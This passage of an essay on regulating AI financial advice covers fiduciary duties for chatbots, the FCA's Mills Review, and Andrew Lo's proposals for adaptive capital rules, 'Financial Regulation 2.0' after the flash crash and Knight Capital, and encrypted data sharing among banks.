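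Solowey and Marks therefore disagree most over disclaimers. If the warning were clear enough, Solowey would often let the developer off and treat the LLM itself as Ruth's fiduciary, provided she had asked it for investment advice and it had agreed. He concedes that recovering money from an LLM would currently be close to impossible, though he imagines programs that might one day hold funds of their own. Ruth might also be able to cancel trades an AI agent had made in breach of its duty, but this would not help her if she had bought the fund herself on the chatbot's advice. Marks's approach answers Lo's worry better, because a deployer has assets to lose.

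### Licences or existing rules?

Lawsuits come after the money is lost, and many victims of bad advice never sue. In *Regulating Robo-Advisors in an Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Schwarcz, Baker and Logue (2025) propose controls both before and after the advice is given. A robo-adviser that uses generative AI to match consumers with financial products would need a licence, and all robo-advisers would owe stronger duties of care and loyalty. They argue that AI can now imitate a human adviser well enough to persuade large numbers of people to buy costly and inappropriate products, and that current US rules do too little to prevent this.

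Solowey objects that licensing general LLMs would become "regulatory whack-a-mole", because the same model can write a poem or a portfolio and anyone may run an open-source copy. Lo has a similar worry about guardrails, since anyone with a computer and some data can build a model without them. This is a good reason not to expect a licence to cover every model, but a weaker objection to licensing companies that sell advice to millions of people, because those companies are easy to find.

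Britain has so far preferred to use its existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms, published a review of AI in retail finance by its executive director Sheldon Mills on 6 July 2026. In its response, the FCA defended relying on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their areas of a firm. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects both to stay unchanged, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

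The Senior Managers Regime addresses Lo's complaint fairly directly, since it gives the regulator a person to punish even when software made the recommendation. But it covers only firms inside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between regulated and unregulated business. The first of the seven recommendations in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is to "secure and adapt" that perimeter. A&O Shearman says the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months, which means by early January 2027. According to PYMNTS, the Mills Review found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise they lack the protections that come with a licensed adviser.

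## How should rules and regulators keep up with the technology?

Many British consumers already take financial advice from chatbots that the FCA does not regulate. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, a member of the FCA's board, warned that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was blurring, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). Lo made a similar complaint about banks and trading firms long before LLMs. He set out most of his remedies between 2012 and 2018, usually with co-authors, and has applied only some of them to AI advice.

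### Why rules tighten after the crash

After a financial crisis, legislators impose strict rules. Then markets recover, people forget why the rules seemed necessary, and the restrictions weaken until the next bubble bursts. In 2015 Lo and the Princeton ecologist Simon Levin saw this cycle starting again. They wrote in *A new approach to financial regulation* that some legislators were already trying to soften the Dodd–Frank Act, though it was only five years old and about a fifth of it had yet to take effect. As the tenth anniversary of the 2008 crisis approached, Lo warned in *If regulations don't bend, they'll break* that the latest rollback would probably increase systemic risk, the risk that failures spread through the whole financial system.

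Regulators are human, so Lo expects them to relax when everyone else does. In a podcast from about 2018, *MIT’s Lo on adaptive regulation, cryptocurrencies and machine learning*, he traced these swings in vigilance to "our own perceptions of risk". He proposes adaptive regulation, in which requirements change with measured risk, whether or not anyone feels alarmed. Institutional Investor's *Next Generation Regulation May Better Detect Systemic Risk* quotes him calling for rules that aren't "prone to the same behavioral biases as human regulators".

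Levin and Lo compare such rules to the immune system, which watches for invaders, responds quickly in a general way, then adapts to the particular threat and remembers it. Their most specific proposal is to let limits on leverage (how much an institution borrows relative to its own money) vary with the riskiness of its assets and with risk in the wider economy. The legal scholars Awrey and Judge (2020) make a similar diagnosis in *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, where they argue that current approaches to regulation don't match a complex, changing financial system.

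### How a fixed limit loses its grip

Lo worked out the mathematics with Thomas Brennan, a law professor. In 2014 Brennan and Lo, in *Dynamic Loss Probabilities and Implications for Financial Regulation*, expressed the aim of much financial regulation as a single condition:

Probability (loss over a period > X) < γ

Here X is a loss large enough to destabilise the institution, and γ is the small probability of such a loss that the regulator will tolerate. If a bank can't withstand a loss of $100 million in a month and the regulator accepts a probability of 0.5%, the bank should lose that much no more than once every 200 months on average. Regulators usually try to limit this probability by fixing something they can observe, such as the minimum capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). But a fixed minimum gives the same protection over time only if the riskiness of the assets doesn't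 change.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose a bank has capital equal to 10% of its assets, and the monthly returns on those assets follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. At first the volatility, or standard deviation, of the returns is 4%. A loss that wipes out the capital is then 2.5 standard deviations from the average and has a probability of 0.6%, or about once in 13 years. If volatility doubles to 8%, the same loss is only 1.25 standard deviations away. Its probability rises to 10.6%, or about once every nine months, though the bank still complies with the 10% rule. Under these assumptions, the capital needed is:

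Capital = z × volatility

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the tolerated probability. To get back to 0.6%, the regulator would have to require 2.5 × 8%, or 20%.

Brennan and Lo use the same formula to show how a requirement would have to change to keep risk constant, and they find a similar pattern in practice. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) sets the deposits, or margin, that traders must post using software called SPAN, which typically revalues each portfolio under 16 scenarios. Its margins on euro futures rose and fell with the euro's volatility over the previous 125 trading days. By contrast, the Federal Reserve changed its initial margin requirement for shares 24 times after 1934, but as of 2014 it had not changed it for 40 years.

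For banks, the usual example of an adaptive rule is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can draw on in a bust. Institutional Investor presents it as an example of what Lo wants, but Brennan and Lo thought such buffers "may not be responsive enough" because the proposals for them did not model how the probability of loss changes. The buffers are also less automatic than Lo's argument requires, since officials generally decide when to change them. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, but the Federal Reserve could not do the same because it had kept its own at zero throughout the preceding boom.

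The two examples also conflict. CME margins rise when markets become turbulent, which is when a countercyclical buffer should fall. Brennan and Lo show that as American stock market volatility declined between 2002 and mid-2007, brokers offered hedge funds more leverage. A rule based only on recent volatility would have allowed that borrowing just before the crisis. Levin and Lo's version might have detected the danger by also tracking risk in the whole economy, but on the podcast Lo conceded that "we don’t yet have an aggregate measure of system-wide risk".

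### The flash crash, Knight Capital and "Financial Regulation 2.0"

Some failures happen too fast for any capital rule to help. Kirilenko and Lo (2013) studied several in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*. Andrei Kirilenko had just spent two years as chief economist of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets.

On 6 May 2010, an automated program rapidly sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about ten minutes, until they reached the limit of what they would hold and began trading them among themselves. Other algorithms spread the fall in prices to individual shares. Accenture traded at a penny and Apple at $100,000 before prices recovered. The whole episode lasted about 33 minutes. The official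 investigation attributed this "flash crash" to the interaction of several activities across the market rather than to any single organisation.

Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. In *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the financial system*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Lo (2016) noted that the CFTC's investigators had only a list of completed trades. Such a list does not include cancelled orders.

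In August 2012, Knight Capital lost $457.6 million because of a fault in its own software. The firm was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, which the SEC had approved less than a month before its launch. Knight's new software set off old code that the firm had not used since 2003, and within half an hour unintended orders had disrupted almost 150 stocks. Kirilenko and Lo blame both the bug and the technological arms race between exchanges and brokers that made Knight hurry.

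They considered banning high-frequency trading, taxing transactions and making trades happen at fixed intervals, but concluded that these measures would treat only symptoms. Instead, they proposed four principles they called "Financial Regulation 2.0".

Regulation should be "systems-engineered". Most financial rules end up as computer code, so regulators should treat a market as one system of software, hardware and people, and borrow methods from industries such as nuclear power. Before the flash crash, for example, testing each algorithm separately would not have revealed what they would do together.

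It should also be "safeguards-heavy", with automatic checks at several levels, because people can't react quickly enough in live trading. Knight's orders had no volume caps, and a cap at the firm or the exchange could have stopped many of them.

The third principle, "transparency-rich", concerns the regulators' own technology. Firms would give regulators the code that implements each rule and the data they used to test it, and the regulators' "bots" would audit them continuously. Kirilenko and Lo describe a trader who faked demand for a stock, sold at the inflated price and cancelled the fake orders in 839 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to do by hand or for a human supervisor to spot as it happened.

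Finally, regulation should be "platform-neutral", meaning it should not favour particular operating systems, databases or other core technologies. Otherwise it would lock in old methods and protect established firms. Kirilenko and Lo admit that the principles may seem unrealistic, but point to the legal entity identifier, a machine-readable code for each party to a financial transaction, as an initiative that already fits them.

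### Better tools for regulators

In the BIS paper, Lo also describes how regulators could use computing power themselves, and suggests treating the law as software. He had analysed the entire US Code (the permanent federal statutes) with Li, Azar, Larochelle and Hill, using measures of software quality such as the number of words, the number of conditions and exceptions, and the pattern of cross-references.

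Lo and his co-authors mapped the law as a network, with each section as a point and each cross-reference as an arrow. The "core" is the largest group of sections in which following the arrows can lead from any section to any other, so a change to one could affect all the rest. A 2009 spending act had a very small core because it mostly listed unrelated programmes. The Dodd–Frank Act was far more tangled, and Title 12 of the US Code, which governs banking, was more tangled still. Lo would start any banking reform by simplifying the core sections without changing what they require, which programmers call refactoring.

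A legislator could use such a map to see which provisions to reread before amending one of them. The map doesn't show how banks are connected, so it can't be used to predict which bank's failure would cause another to fail. Cross-references are also an imperfect sign of dependence, because a section may cite another only for a definition.

To measure systemic risk, regulators need data that firms want to keep secret. Lo proposes secure multi-party computation, a set of methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own figures. His examples use conference guests' salaries and the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. As a simpler illustration, suppose banks A, B and C have exposures of 30, 50 and 20 to the same risky market. Each bank splits its figure into three random parts, which can be negative, keeps one and sends one to each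 of the other two.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Secret exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's figure | 12 | 45 | −27 | 30 |
| Bank B's figure | −8 | 21 | 37 | 50 |
| Bank C's figure | 33 | −19 | 6 | 20 |
| Sum the holder publishes | 37 | 47 | 16 | |

Each bank adds up the parts it holds and publishes only that sum. The regulator adds the published sums, 37, 47 and 16, to get the correct total of 100, but cannot work out any bank's exposure.

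Lo acknowledges that participants could collude in a simple version of the method, but says that cheat-proof versions exist. No version, however, can protect a bank if all the others collude. If A and B share their figures, they can subtract their combined 80 from the published total and find that C has 20. The method works better with dozens of banks. It can't detect a bank that enters a false figure, so Lo would keep periodic examinations.

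A total can also hide danger. Exposures of 98, 1 and 1 also add up to 100, but they would leave one bank much more vulnerable. The methods Lo developed with Abbe and Khandani partly address this, because they can also calculate measures of concentration such as the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. The index would be 0.38 for the banks in the table and 0.96 for the banks with exposures of 98, 1 and 1.

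For failures that happen anyway, Lo suggests an agency like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The NTSB can demand evidence but does not regulate anyone, so it is free to criticise regulators. Its accident reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which encourages the people involved to be candid.

### Can a formula regulate a bank?

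Banks can exploit a rule that follows a formula. For example, a fund that sells insurance against market crashes collects small, steady premiums and appears to have low volatility until a crash comes, so a rule based on volatility would require it to hold very little capital. Brennan and Lo accept that firms may invent products to get around badly designed limits. They also note that SPAN's users can enter a separate minimum by hand for portfolios containing certain risky options. Even the system they present as a model therefore needs human judgment, which weakens Lo's hope of keeping human bias out of the rules.

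The formula can also rest on a bad measure of risk. In the illustration, returns followed a normal distribution, so a loss of more than 10% had a probability of 0.6%. The probability would be about 6.5% under one of the fatter-tailed distributions that Brennan and Lo tried (Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom), with its scale set at the same 4%. In August 2007, when many hedge funds with similar portfolios sold at once, Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, one such day would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so the model was almost certainly wrong.

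Automatic tightening could make a crisis worse. When the requirement in the illustration jumps from 10% to 20%, a bank with $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital has to raise another $10 billion or sell half its assets. If many banks sell, prices fall and volatility rises, which raises the requirement again. Brennan and Lo discuss this spiral and reply that frequent small changes make a sudden large one less likely. That is a good answer when risk builds up gradually, but frequent adjustments would not help much if volatility doubled in a week.

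Other critics doubt that regulators should attempt such calculations at all. According to Bloomberg View, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England pointed out that a dog catches a frisbee by following a simple rule of thumb, and suggested that regulators might also do better with simpler rules. Lo considers Haldane like-minded, and his own plan to simplify banking law has a similar aim, but a capital requirement that depends on constantly updated risk estimates is not simple. The economist Arnold Kling goes further in *Regulation and Financial Complexity*, arguing that regulators will never have the information to predict how their rules will change behaviour. Encrypted sharing would give regulators better data about current exposures, but they still wouldn't know how banks will respond to a new rule.

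Changing rules also create uncertainty for firms. A fixed 10% requirement is crude, but a bank can plan a ten-year loan around it. Brennan and Lo recognise the preference in securities law for "clear bright lines", and suggest "clear bright principles" instead, such as a fixed ceiling on the probability of a large loss. A bank would then know the target, but it could forecast next year's requirement only if the regulator published the formula, which would make the formula easier to game.

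### From trading algorithms to chatbots

Lo's proposals for adaptive limits, Financial Regulation 2.0 and encrypted data sharing, and his analysis of statutes as software, predate ChatGPT and concern banks, markets and legislation. In 2024 he and Ross applied the warning from Knight Capital to LLMs, asking readers to imagine the unintended consequences if ordinary investors could use similar software through an easy LLM interface to their brokerage accounts. Retail brokerages have since begun to offer something close to that. Lo and Ross did not apply the rest of the older work, including the four principles, to LLMs.

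Their ideas for overseeing LLMs are newer. Besides the "regulatory co-design" in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, they want AI that audits tax returns and looks for fraud to counter AI that helps people evade rules. One of their open questions is whether the SEC and FINRA have the right expertise to oversee AI-specific rules. Central banks have a related problem. In September 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* featured Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, on how to protect financial stability as AI becomes more autonomous.

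The regulator's bot would probably be the easiest of the older ideas to adapt. Ross and Lo's 1,000 invented clients are almost a template for it. The SEC could send such clients to a firm's chatbot every month and check whether someone like Ruth, who needs $50,000 for a roof, gets a different portfolio from someone who doesn't. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which proposes it. The source code that Kirilenko and Lo wanted firms to hand over would be less useful, because an LLM's code reveals very little about the advice it will give.

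Adaptive limits would be harder to apply to AI financial advice. Brennan and Lo's condition requires a loss in dollars and a tolerated probability, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a breach of fiduciary duty. The SEC could require more human review when a chatbot's advice starts to depend on fewer facts about each client, but it would first have to decide how few facts should trigger the review.

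An auditing LLM could also miss the problem if it checked only a chatbot's explanations. In Ross and Lo's experiment, the explanations could sound personalized even when the portfolios were not. An examiner would need enough expertise to have the auditing system compare the portfolios as well.
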